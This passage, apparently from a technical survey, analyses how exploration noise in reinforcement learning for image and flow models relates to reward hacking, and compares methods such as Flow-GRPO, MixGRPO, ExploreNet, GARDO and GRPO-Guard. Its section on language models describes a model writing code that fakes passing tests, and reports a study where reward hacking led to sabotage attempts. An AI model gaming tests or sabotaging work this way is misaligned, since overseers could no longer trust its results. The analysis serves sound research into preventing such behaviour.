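*Dynamic-TreeRPO* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) arranges the noisy steps of a MixGRPO-style window as a binary tree. A tree of depth 4 produces eight images, and the program computes the steps before the first split only once. If the tree begins after 10 of 25 steps, this takes 130 step computations instead of 200. Images that share steps tend to look alike, so the method adds stronger noise at each level of the tree to counter this.

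Their update still computes each image's advantage from its own final reward rather than from branch averages, so the tree mainly saves computation and adds variety. A separate supervised term pulls every level toward the best image in the group. Fu and colleagues report gains of 4.9% on HPS-v2.1 and 8.66% on ImageReward over the best earlier method, with nearly 50% better training efficiency. Because the full method also includes the supervised term and new clipping limits, these figures don't show how much the branching contributed.

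### Different goals for different stages

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, leave the noise as it is and change what the model is rewarded for at each stage. Their method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), tracks the signal-to-noise ratio and how quickly the predicted image's match to the prompt is changing. It uses these to divide denoising into three stages:

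- In the early stage, the reward is the squared distance between the current latent and the starting noise, which encourages the model to leave the noise behind quickly.
- In the middle stage, it is the ordinary preference reward plus a bonus for large changes between successive predicted images. The bonus turns into a penalty when a change makes the image match the prompt less well.
- In the late stage, the reward falls as the predicted image moves away from what the original model would have produced.

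With PickScore as the reward, DDPO took 10.4 hours to train Stable Diffusion to a score of 22.2, and adding the full SGPO method cut that to 6.6 hours. Training took 9.0 hours with only the middle-stage reward and 6.8 with the early-stage reward added, so most of the speedup came from the early and middle stages.

In another test, they trained several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared the images on other measures. One was Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a collection of images is from a reference collection, so lower is better. SGPO scored 49 and DDPO scored 95. The paper gives no value for the original model, which suggests that its images were the reference. If so, SGPO was partly trained to do well on this measure, because the late-stage reward penalizes departures from the original model's images.

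Yan and colleagues argue that early steps are unsuitable for preference rewards because early actions are too weakly linked to the final image. MixGRPO did well with a fixed window that applied preference rewards to exactly those steps. The two results may be compatible. DDPO adds noise throughout, so later noise can hide the effect of an early choice. In MixGRPO, everything after the window is deterministic, so an early choice has a much clearer effect on the score.

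### Learning where to put the noise within a step

All of these methods add equally strong noise to every number in the latent at a given step. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is inefficient because some parts of the latent affect the image far more than others. The latent in SD3.5-M has 16 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole image. Disturbing some channels changes the objects and layout, while disturbing others changes only fine details.

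ExploreNet is a second network, built from a copy of SD3.5-M, that sets the noise scale for every number in the latent. Before each denoising step, it takes the current latent, the step and the prompt as input and outputs a score for each number. The program shifts and rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, clips them to the range −1 to 1, and takes their exponentials. The resulting noise is between 0.37 and 2.7 times as strong as Flow-GRPO's. Rescaling prevents the network from turning up the noise everywhere. After training, developers discard ExploreNet and use the image generator on its own.

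Each training iteration generates 24 images for each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the network's reward is the spread of rewards across the 24 images it helped produce. Training compares the 64 spreads and makes the noise drawn in high-spread groups more likely. The image generator learns from the same images through ordinary GRPO advantages.

Li and colleagues tested whether a wider spread in rewards helps learning before building their method around it. They generated 16 images per prompt with ordinary noise and trained on eight of them. One run kept the four best and four worst images to maximize the spread, another kept eight at random, and a third kept the eight with the most similar rewards. The training reward was GenEval2, which breaks a prompt into questions about objects, counts, attributes and positions and has a vision-language model answer them.

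| Images kept | GenEval2 after training |
|---|---|
| Greatest spread | 0.465 |
| Random | 0.386 |
| Smallest spread | 0.258 |

The original model scored 0.238, so training on the most similar images barely improved it. This fits with GRPO magnifying trivial differences in reward. *What Matters in RL for Diffusion Models?* (2026) supports the result with PickScore, where selecting images with the largest differences in reward reached Flow-GRPO's final score of 22.92 in 2.2 times fewer steps and ended at 23.14.

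A network that generates images for spread, rather than selecting them, could also increase the spread by ruining some of them, because a ruined image and a good one get very different rewards. The clipping limits how much ExploreNet could ruin images, and its results suggest that this wasn't the main effect.

### ExploreNet's results

The main comparison used three training runs per method. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs.

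| Measure | Before training | Flow-GRPO | ExploreNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 | 0.238 | 0.496 ± 0.003 | 0.566 ± 0.032 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.696 ± 0.010 | 0.735 ± 0.010 |
| VVRBench-Fast (layout) | 0.756 | 0.765 ± 0.006 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 ± 0.026 | 1.277 ± 0.015 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.517 | 5.496 ± 0.026 | 5.664 ± 0.060 |

ExploreNet scored higher than Flow-GRPO on all nine of the paper's measures, although only GenEval2 was part of the training reward. Three annotators compared images for 72 prompts and preferred ExploreNet's 66% of the time, with ties counted as half. ExploreNet trailed Flow-GRPO for the first 600 of 3,000 updates and then pulled ahead. Each of its updates took 25% longer, but it led after equal training time, by 0.532 to 0.496 on GenEval2.

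ExploreNet did about as well as a method that generated 48 images per prompt and kept the 24 with the greatest spread of rewards. In a single run of each, ExploreNet scored 0.567 on GenEval2 and the other method scored 0.555. With groups of eight, ExploreNet scored 0.539 and Flow-GRPO 0.450. Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of rollouts matters more than the quantity, but the runs with groups of eight covered three times as many prompts per iteration, so the total number of images was the same.

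The advantage nearly disappeared with 10 denoising steps instead of 25, where the scores were 0.427 and 0.415.

To see where the noise went, the researchers disturbed one channel at a time and measured how much the picture changed. Channels that got more noise from ExploreNet tended to change the picture more, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 channels. People saw the same pattern in images from the original model. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the change at 2.23 for the quarter of channels with the most noise and 1.52 for the quarter with the least.

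### Was it the shape of the noise or the amount?

ExploreNet also added more noise overall. If it doubles the standard deviation of the noise on one number and halves it on another, their variances become 4 and 0.25 times the original, an average of about 2.1 times. In the main runs, its average noise variance was about twice Flow-GRPO's.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a control that multiplied all of Flow-GRPO's noise by 1.41, which kept the average variance the same but spread it evenly. The table compares single runs.

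| Measure | Flow-GRPO | Uniform extra noise | ExploreNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 | 0.498 | 0.437 | 0.567 |
| Language model judge | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| GenEval | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| VVRBench-Fast | 0.762 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| PickScore | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.301 | 0.303 | 0.302 |
| HPSv3 | 8.31 | 8.42 | 8.66 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.50 | 5.51 | 5.60 |
| ImageReward | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.26 |

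The control, which used uniform noise, did better than Flow-GRPO on seven of the nine measures. It did worse on GenEval2 and with the judge, which scored images for the same 80 test prompts, so the paper's conclusion that extra noise without the right shape lowers performance holds only for those two. Uniform noise achieved 81% of ExploreNet's gain on GenEval and 48% of its gain on ImageReward, but only 8% of its gain in aesthetic score. Some of the differences between the control and Flow-GRPO are no larger than the variation between runs, but the one on GenEval is about four times Flow-GRPO's standard deviation. The control's higher GenEval score also can't be explained by it learning less, because the original model scored only 0.616.

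There is fairly good evidence that the shape of the noise matters. At the same average variance, ExploreNet beat the control on eight of nine measures, and its 0.13 lead on GenEval2 is about four times the standard deviation between its own runs. But the comparison doesn't show that better exploration caused the gain. The update calculates probabilities as if the noise were uniform, so a number with twice the noise gets an update twice as large, whereas using the true noise scale would make the update half as large as usual. ExploreNet therefore also concentrates learning on the influential channels, which might account for some of the gain. Training on the same shaped noise with the true scale in the update would help separate the two effects.

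The control is weaker evidence about the amount of noise. It tests one higher level in one run, and it keeps Flow-GRPO's correction at its original strength although the noise has nearly twice the variance. With 25 equal steps, an image should have a noise level of 0.460 after the step from t = 0.5. Flow-GRPO leaves 0.462, and the control leaves 0.483 where a full correction would leave 0.465. The control therefore combined more exploration with grainier images, which may partly explain why it fell behind on GenEval2. ExploreNet has the same flaw on average, so the flaw can't explain its lead over the control.

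The control's noise corresponds to a = 0.99 on Flow-GRPO's scale. Zou and colleagues found similar performance for a between 1.0 and 2.0 with their more accurate sampler, so this much noise isn't necessarily harmful. In the ExploreNet experiments, the shape of the noise mattered most for the reward used in training, while the amount of noise alone may explain much of the improvement on GenEval.

### Can noise on the finished output replace noise along the way?

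A simpler way to explore would be to generate an output as usual and then add noise to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot control in *π-StepNFT*. Their models, π0 and π0.5, take camera images and a written instruction and use a flow model to generate the next few arm movements in four denoising steps. A simulator then carries out the movements, and the reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

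Their method adds noise at every denoising step, with standard deviations of about 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. Like DiffusionNFT, it compares two mirrored versions of the velocity, but it measures which version better explains a single denoising step that occurred, instead of working backward from the finished output. After a success, training favors the version closer to the new model, and after a failure it favors the opposite one.

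For comparison, the researchers added noise only to the finished movements, not to the steps, at levels of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. When the robot carried out the noisy movements but training used the clean ones, training failed immediately. When training also used the noisy movements, the success rate at 0.01 reached 74% to 78%, about the same as training without step noise and far below the full method. At 0.1, the success rate reached 60% with slow updates, but training failed with fast ones, and it always failed at 0.2.

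One plausible reason is that later denoising steps can turn early noise into a different but coherent movement, whereas noise added to the finished movement only makes it jittery. The same would apply to images, where early noise can move a dog to the other side of the picture, while noise added to the finished picture only makes it grainy.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of the noise's position, because the full method also learns from individual steps. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the noise along the path but trained toward the finished movement, and training collapsed under fast updates. Training was stable when each update used the observed next step as its target. Noise along the path therefore helped only when the update could learn from it.

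With both in place, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 57.6% to 92.0% for π0 and from 77.1% to 94.0% for π0.5. A GRPO method with step noise reached 90.0% and 91.5%. A method that also trained a second network to estimate future rewards, which let it credit different movements differently, reached 96.0% and 97.9%.

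## When does exploration noise lead to reward hacking?

Random sampling can turn up anything that raises the reward, including behavior that the developer would reject. In Flow-GRPO's text-rendering task, for example, the reward measures how accurately a picture of a sign shows the requested words. Noise could lead to reward hacking there in three ways:

- A random draw produces a picture filled with lettering and little else. It scores well, so training makes such pictures more common. The flaw was already in the reward, and noise helped the model find it.
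- Noise leaves grain in the training images, and the program that reads the signs ranks the images partly by their grain.
- One image starts from static that happens to suit a large, clear sign, so it gets the highest reward. The update reinforces the random changes at its later steps, although these may have done nothing for the sign.

A cleaner sampler removes the grain from images, and starting every image from the same initial noise removes a difference that training can't control. Neither change fixes a reward that gives high scores to images full of text.

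### Starting every image from the same noise

Xue and colleagues report that starting the videos in a group from different noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training. DanceGRPO therefore starts every video in a group from the same noise. The published evidence is only one hacked video shown next to a normal one, for a single prompt about a splash of water in a glass, with no scores.

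In the MixGRPO paper, Li and colleagues tested the same choice on images by training FLUX both ways.

| Starting noise in a group | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 |
| Different for each image | 0.342 | 0.228 | 1.448 |
| Shared | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 |

These scores can't support the paper's conclusion that shared noise reduces reward hacking. The same shared-noise scores appear elsewhere in the paper for a model trained on these three rewards. Reward hacking raises the training reward by definition, so a model that hacked more could have scored higher. A better test would compare the two models using a judge not used in training, ideally at the same training reward. The paper uses a fourth judge, Unified Reward, in most of its other comparisons but gives no score from it here.

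The scores do show that the model learned more from shared noise, as theory predicts. If starting noise causes 90% of the variance in reward within a group and step noise causes 10%, step noise has a correlation of 0.32 with the reward and raises it in only about 60% of the images that score above average. With shared starting noise, only step noise differs within the group, so it raises the reward in every image that scores above average.

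However, misplaced credit of this kind doesn't push the model toward exploiting a flaw in the reward. Starting noise is independent of step noise, so its effect on the update averages out over many groups. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the same whether or not the images share their starting noise. Different starting noise should therefore make learning slower and less stable. An unstable run can also end in ugly videos, so without the rewards we can't tell whether DanceGRPO's example shows reward hacking or instability.

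Sharing the starting noise also reduces exploration. Suppose that 1% of starting noise samples lead to a certain layout. In a group of 12 images, the size DanceGRPO uses, different starting noise gives an 11% chance that at least one image has the layout, and GRPO can compare that image with the others. With shared noise, only 1% of groups start from a suitable sample. If the later steps don't change the layout, all 12 images in such a group have it, so GRPO can't compare it with other layouts. Shared noise can therefore hide both rare exploits and rare improvements. Strong noise in the early steps can restore some of the variety.

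### Does noise outside the trained steps cause hacking?

Shared starting noise removes only one source of misplaced credit. DanceGRPO also adds noise at steps it doesn't train on, and that noise can affect which image gets the highest reward, whereas MixGRPO adds noise only at the steps it trains on. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe an even stricter method called G²RPO, which adds noise at a single randomly chosen step in each training iteration, so any difference in reward must come from that step.

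The MixGRPO paper has a fairer test of this than the comparison on starting noise. Li and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, then scored the images with judges not used in training.

| Method | HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | CLIPScore | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.313 | 0.388 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.367 | 0.349 | 3.270 |
| MixGRPO | 0.373 | 0.372 | 3.370 |

MixGRPO reached a slightly higher training reward and worsened the other two measures less. Its images still matched their prompts less well than the original model's, as measured by CLIPScore. The two methods train on different steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra noise, but it is the best evidence here that removing such noise reduces hacking.

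### When noise spoils what the reward model sees

Large SDE steps leave excess grain in the image, and Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS) removes it. Li and colleagues warn that this grain can lead reward models to favor fine texture over good structure. When they switched MixGRPO from the ordinary SDE update to CPS, ImageReward rose from 1.629 to 1.645 and HPS-v2.1 from 0.367 to 0.369. Unified Reward rose only slightly, from 3.418 to 3.419.

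Grain therefore seems to have caused little hacking in that experiment. But MixGRPO's FLUX runs lasted at most 300 iterations, so the moving window of noisy steps never reached the last ten or so steps, which could still clean up the image. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add noise throughout, so grain is more likely to affect their rankings.

The damage from reward hacking can still occur in the late denoising steps. Li and colleagues generated images with the trained model for the first part of denoising and the original model for the rest.

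| Share of steps using the trained model | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.313 | 1.089 | 3.369 |
| 60% | 0.362 | 1.598 | 3.407 |
| 80% | 0.366 | 1.610 | 3.411 |
| 100% | 0.369 | 1.607 | 3.378 |

Using the trained model for the last fifth of the steps added 0.003 to HPS-v2.1 but removed most of the gain in Unified Reward. The training had improved the layout and also changed the fine detail in a way that scored highly on only some metrics.

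Scoring errors matter most when rewards within a group are nearly equal, because GRPO then magnifies the errors. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* that rewards within a group bunch together as video training goes on, and they argue that small random differences can then drive the updates. Their method gives less weight to any part of the reward that no longer separates the videos. With the same reward model, it slightly raised a small video generator's total on VBench, a set of video quality tests, from 79.58 to 79.84, while DanceGRPO slightly lowered it to 79.46.

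A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SD3.5-M without a KL penalty. After training on text rendering, the score from HPSv3, a preference model that was not part of the reward, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.11 with the division and to 8.32 without it. After training on GenEval, it had fallen to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it. Removing the division prevented only 13% of the drop in the first task and 6% in the second, so magnified scoring errors were a minor cause of hacking in both.

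### Exploits and neglected quality

Most of the damage in these experiments comes from what the reward measures. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that as Flow-GRPO trained on text rendering, lettering took up more and more of each picture, until the model stopped following the rest of the prompt. In video, a reward for motion can favor flicker and a shaking camera.

Such exploits can develop gradually. Among 24 pictures of a sign, some will have slightly larger lettering, and if larger letters are easier to read, those pictures score higher. Each update then makes the model's lettering a little larger. A small amount of noise is enough to start this process, so the discovery formula, which treats a behavior as either present or absent, understates how easily a model can reach an exploit in small steps.

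The model also affects whether a reward leads to an exploit. Xue and colleagues trained two image generators on HPS-v2.1 alone and saw unnatural, "oily" images.

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, before training | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before training | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
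| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |

The same reward made FLUX worse at following prompts but made Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker model, better at it. A weak model can probably raise its score by fixing obvious mistakes, which a strong model makes less often. Adding CLIPScore to the reward reversed the harm to FLUX without changing the noise.

Image quality can also fall when lowering it doesn't raise the reward. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains, say, four giraffes. If the detector recognizes blurred giraffes as easily as sharp ones, the reward doesn't favor sharpness, and random errors in the updates can gradually degrade it, along with anything else the reward doesn't measure.

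### What a KL penalty prevents

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. They then generated images from DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and measured their quality with DeQA, a model that rates images.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
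| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, the model reached the same score with and without the KL penalty, but without it DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77. This fits the formula for the KL optimum, in which the trained model keeps the original model's preference for sharp pictures over blurred ones that earn the same reward. Training took longer with the penalty, but the model eventually reached the same high reward, so Liu and colleagues say the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early.

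An exploit that earns a higher reward than an honest solution is harder to contain. Suppose the original model produces the exploit once in 1,000 images and it earns 0.1 more than the alternatives. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the optimal model would produce it in about 1.2% of images, but with a weight of 0.01, it would do so in about 96%. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts with the penalty in place.

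More step noise weakens the KL penalty, so a noisier run might hack the reward more even if the extra exploration does no harm. A fair test of noise would therefore have to adjust the penalty's weight as well.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out the penalty made little difference to performance, though they give no figures, and DanceGRPO omits it by default. The two findings may differ because of the rewards used. DanceGRPO's main experiments used preference models, which reward image quality directly. Flow-GRPO's quality scores also held up without a penalty when PickScore was the reward, although the images lost variety.

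The finding doesn't hold for rewards that ignore image quality. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on GenEval using DanceGRPO with no KL penalty, its average score from three preference models fell to 88% of its original value, and some images developed horizontal and vertical stripes, despite DanceGRPO's shared starting noise.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image also discourages changes that the developer wants. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on two other scores, from an aesthetic model and ImageReward. For example, if the training reward is text accuracy and an image beats 95% of the batch on it but only 40% and 30% on the other two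 scores, the difference is 0.60. The images with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty doesn't eventually block all progress, and gives larger advantages to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results from separate runs on two rewards, GenEval (2,000 training steps) and text rendering (600 steps).

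| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| KL penalty on all images, weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

(The run with a penalty on all images also left out the division by the standard deviation.)

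HPSv3 is the fairest of the paper's measures here. The paper also counts the aesthetic model and ImageReward as unseen tests, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. Measured by HPSv3, GARDO avoided most of the drop in image quality on GenEval and all of it on text rendering, with almost no loss of training reward. Penalizing every image preserved quality even better but slowed learning. Flow-GRPO's penalized run reached 0.95 on GenEval with longer training, so GARDO's main advantage may be speed.

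The method depends on its judges making different mistakes, because an exploit that fools all of them would not be penalized. Replacing the reference model also removes any fixed limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of text training, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51, which may indicate slow drift.

### Clipping that fails to restrain rewards

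Clipping is supposed to stop a batch of images from pushing the model too far. Wang and colleagues argue that in flow models it restrains penalties but not rewards. For one number in the latent, let d be how far an update has moved the average result of a step, and let z be the random draw that produced the image, both in units of the noise's standard deviation. The log of the new probability divided by the old one is

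log ratio = d × z − d²/2

The term d × z is as likely to be positive as negative, but the other term always lowers the ratio.

The second term can dominate if the program averages the log ratio over a whole latent. Suppose the latent has 65,536 numbers and an update moves each by 2% of the noise's standard deviation. The random terms largely cancel, leaving a spread of about 0.00008, while the second term stays at −0.0002. Flow-GRPO clips ratios that are more than 0.0001 away from 1, so about 90% of the ratios would be below the lower limit and fewer than 1 in 10,000 above the upper one.

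The upper limit applies to images with positive advantages and the lower limit to those with negative advantages. In this example, the program would keep reinforcing every above-average image, however far the model had already moved, and would ignore most below-average images. When Wang and colleagues measured these ratios in Flow-GRPO, none exceeded the upper limit at any step, and ratios below the lower limit were common only at the last step.

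GRPO-Guard adds d²/2 back and rescales the result so that the limits work similarly at every step. It also reduces the variation in update size between denoising steps from about 20-fold under Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold. Wang and colleagues compared it with the uncorrected methods, without a KL penalty. In the table, quality is the average score from three preference models, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

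| Model and reward | Reward, uncorrected | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, uncorrected | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The uncorrected method is Flow-GRPO for SD3.5-M and DanceGRPO for FLUX. Because the training rewards are nearly equal in each row, the difference in quality is good evidence of less hacking with GRPO-Guard. Some of the difference may come from gentler updates, since GRPO-Guard used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate on SD3.5-M. The quality score can also miss hacking. After Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, all three preference models scored the images higher, yet the people in them had distorted bodies and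 nearly identical faces.

Both the reward model and the training algorithm can contribute to reward hacking. The MixGRPO paper attributes it to the reward model's limitations rather than the algorithm, but GRPO-Guard improved quality by changing only the training, not the reward. Wang and colleagues accept that GRPO-Guard can't repair a flawed reward, and on GenEval it left SD3.5-M well below its original quality.

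### How exploits spread in language models

A language model has no starting noise, so randomness outside its policy can't determine which answer gets the highest reward. But training can still reward lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options, 99% of groups of 16 answers will include at least one right answer, and the update will reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. Over many questions these effects mostly average out, but the updates never teach the model to stop guessing.

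Discovery is the more serious route, especially in programming. A model might, for example, write code that makes the tests report success without solving the problem. How strongly training reinforces this depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose it cheats in 1% of attempts and cheating always earns the full reward of 1. If its honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, the mean reward is 0.109, and cheating scores 0.891 above it. If they succeed 90% of the time, the mean is 0.901, and cheating scores only 0.099 above it. By the simple logit formula, the push toward cheating is nine times as strong on the harder problem. Under GRPO, the push is strongest when a cheat is the only success in its group.

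Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied what happens after a model finds such exploits. So that discovery would not depend on chance, the researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacking strategies, either by training it further on synthetic documents about them or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage.

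Supplying the knowledge raises the probability of an exploit before reinforcement learning begins, much as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled how often their puzzle models would try the hammer. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when a model has already been told about an exploit, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary sampling would produce one. To measure that, researchers would have to count the exploits in each batch from the start of training, before any had been reinforced.

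A higher temperature could favor cheating over honest work. In the two-token example, raising the temperature made a short rare behavior more likely and a long one less likely. An exploit may need only a line or two of code, while an honest solution to a hard problem can need hundreds of tokens. A high temperature could therefore make exploits more common and honest successes rarer, and both changes would push training toward cheating. This prediction comes from a simplified model, and the training-temperature comparisons in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and *TGRL* can't confirm it because they measured accuracy on test problems rather than cheating.

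### Is less exploration safer?

With less exploration, a model may never find an exploit that it would have to produce all at once. Training might even make a rare exploit rarer on problems the model usually solves honestly, as with the hammer in the puzzle world.

Often, though, less exploration only delays the discovery of an exploit. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would probably contain even a one-in-a-million exploit. If a lower temperature made the exploit ten times rarer, a run ten times as long would contain it just as often. If a model can reach an exploit gradually, as with the growing letters on a sign, the delay may be short.

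Restricting exploration can also block the solution the developer wants. He et al. trained SD3.5-M to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on 10 or 11, which the original model almost never drew correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on trained task | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty on all images, weight 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty on all images, weight 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
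| No KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A KL penalty keeps the model close to what it already does, which limits what it will try later, but it doesn't reduce the noise. The stronger penalty reduced accuracy by nearly half on the trained task and by two-thirds on 10 objects. Each model was trained for 2,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

GARDO's results also suggest that more exploration doesn't always lead to more reward hacking. Its variety term gives larger advantages to images with above-average rewards that are unlike the others in their group. This encourages the model to try more kinds of picture without rewarding poor images for being unusual. The model reached the same GenEval score with or without the term, but its HPSv3 score was higher with it (9.27 versus 8.61).

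## What happens when the noise is removed after training?

A well-known example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows how noise during training can shape what an agent learns. The agent must cross a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. In lecture slides from UBC (2021), the agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

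The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top takes 17. Suppose the agent explores by moving in a random direction 10% of the time, as in *Temporal Difference Learning • Part 3 of 4*. It then has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff at each of the ten squares beside it. Over the whole edge, the agent loses about 25 points on average from these falls, far more than it would lose by making four extra moves.

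Sarsa, a learning algorithm, estimates how well each move turns out if the agent keeps exploring, so it learns to stay away from the edge. Q-learning estimates how well each move turns out if every later move is the best one, so it learns the edge route and sometimes falls off during training. Zhong reran the example in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and found the same difference. Once the random moves stop, the edge route is better, but the Sarsa agent still takes the longer one. It would switch only if it kept learning while the exploration faded out.

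GRPO and DDPO resemble Sarsa because they score rollouts that contain the noise. Suppose a language model can solve a problem by a long calculation or by a rougher method. The calculation takes 500 tokens, and at a temperature of 1 each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the answer, so the calculation succeeds 61% of the time. The rough method succeeds 75% of the time at any temperature. Training at a temperature of 1 therefore favors the rough method, even though the calculation would always succeed if the model always picked its top token and that token was never an error.

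A language model can partly avoid this problem, because training can raise the probability it gives the right tokens and so reduce the noise. The grid agent can't change how often it moves at random, and an image generator usually can't change the amount of step noise, which the developer sets.

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) examines models that write a thought and then an answer. The value of a thought is the average reward of the answers sampled after it, so lowering the answer temperature changes the value that training estimates. On a path-prediction task, lowering the answer temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 reduced the endpoint error from 142.7 to 132.2. Keeping it at 1.0 and averaging four answers per thought reduced the error further, to 120.6.

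### Why SDE and ODE sampling can disagree

An ideal pretrained flow model produces the same distribution of images with SDE or ODE sampling, because the SDE's correction cancels the effect of the added noise. The sampler computes this correction from the network's velocity and a formula for the score (the direction toward more probable images). The formula works because the network learned to predict velocities for noisy versions of real images.

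Fine-tuning changes the velocity to raise the reward of the finished images. The program still computes the score with the same formula, but the result may no longer be the true score of the half-finished images the model now produces. If it isn't, the correction and the noise don't cancel, so removing both can change the finished images.

Zou and colleagues note that the two samplers agree only if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely short. Real models don't meet these conditions even before fine-tuning.

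### How large can the reward gap be?

In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the reward gap as the absolute difference between a fine-tuned model's average reward under SDE sampling and under ODE sampling. They measure noise on a scale η, where 0 is the ODE and 1 is the SDE that exactly reverses the noising process.

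They first calculate the gap in average reward for a model that generates single numbers instead of images. The original outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the reward is −(x − 1)², and training can only shift the outputs toward 1. In one version, where the starting noise has a standard deviation of T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T). With η = 1, a penalty weight of 2 and T = 10, their formulas give average rewards of −1.250 with noise and −1.287 without it, a gap of 0.037. When T is 100, the gap is 0.005.

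In a second version, which shrinks the data as it adds noise, the gap falls much faster. The theorem gives a bound of e^(−T²)/2, but the paper's proof supports only the weaker e^(−T²/2)/2.

For more general models, Sheng and colleagues assume that similar inputs give similar predicted scores (with a constant L limiting how fast the score can change), that the average squared size of the score is at most A, and that the reward changes by at most R times the distance between two images. Denoising lasts for a total time of 1. They then prove that

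reward gap ≤ R × C × max(η, η²) × √(1 + A)

where C depends on the noise schedule and L. This allows the gap to grow with the noise but doesn't show how large it will be. In the proof, C grows exponentially with L, and the paper gives no value of C for a real image generator. The bound also applies to an ideal pretrained model, whose true gap is zero, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

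### What happened to image generators

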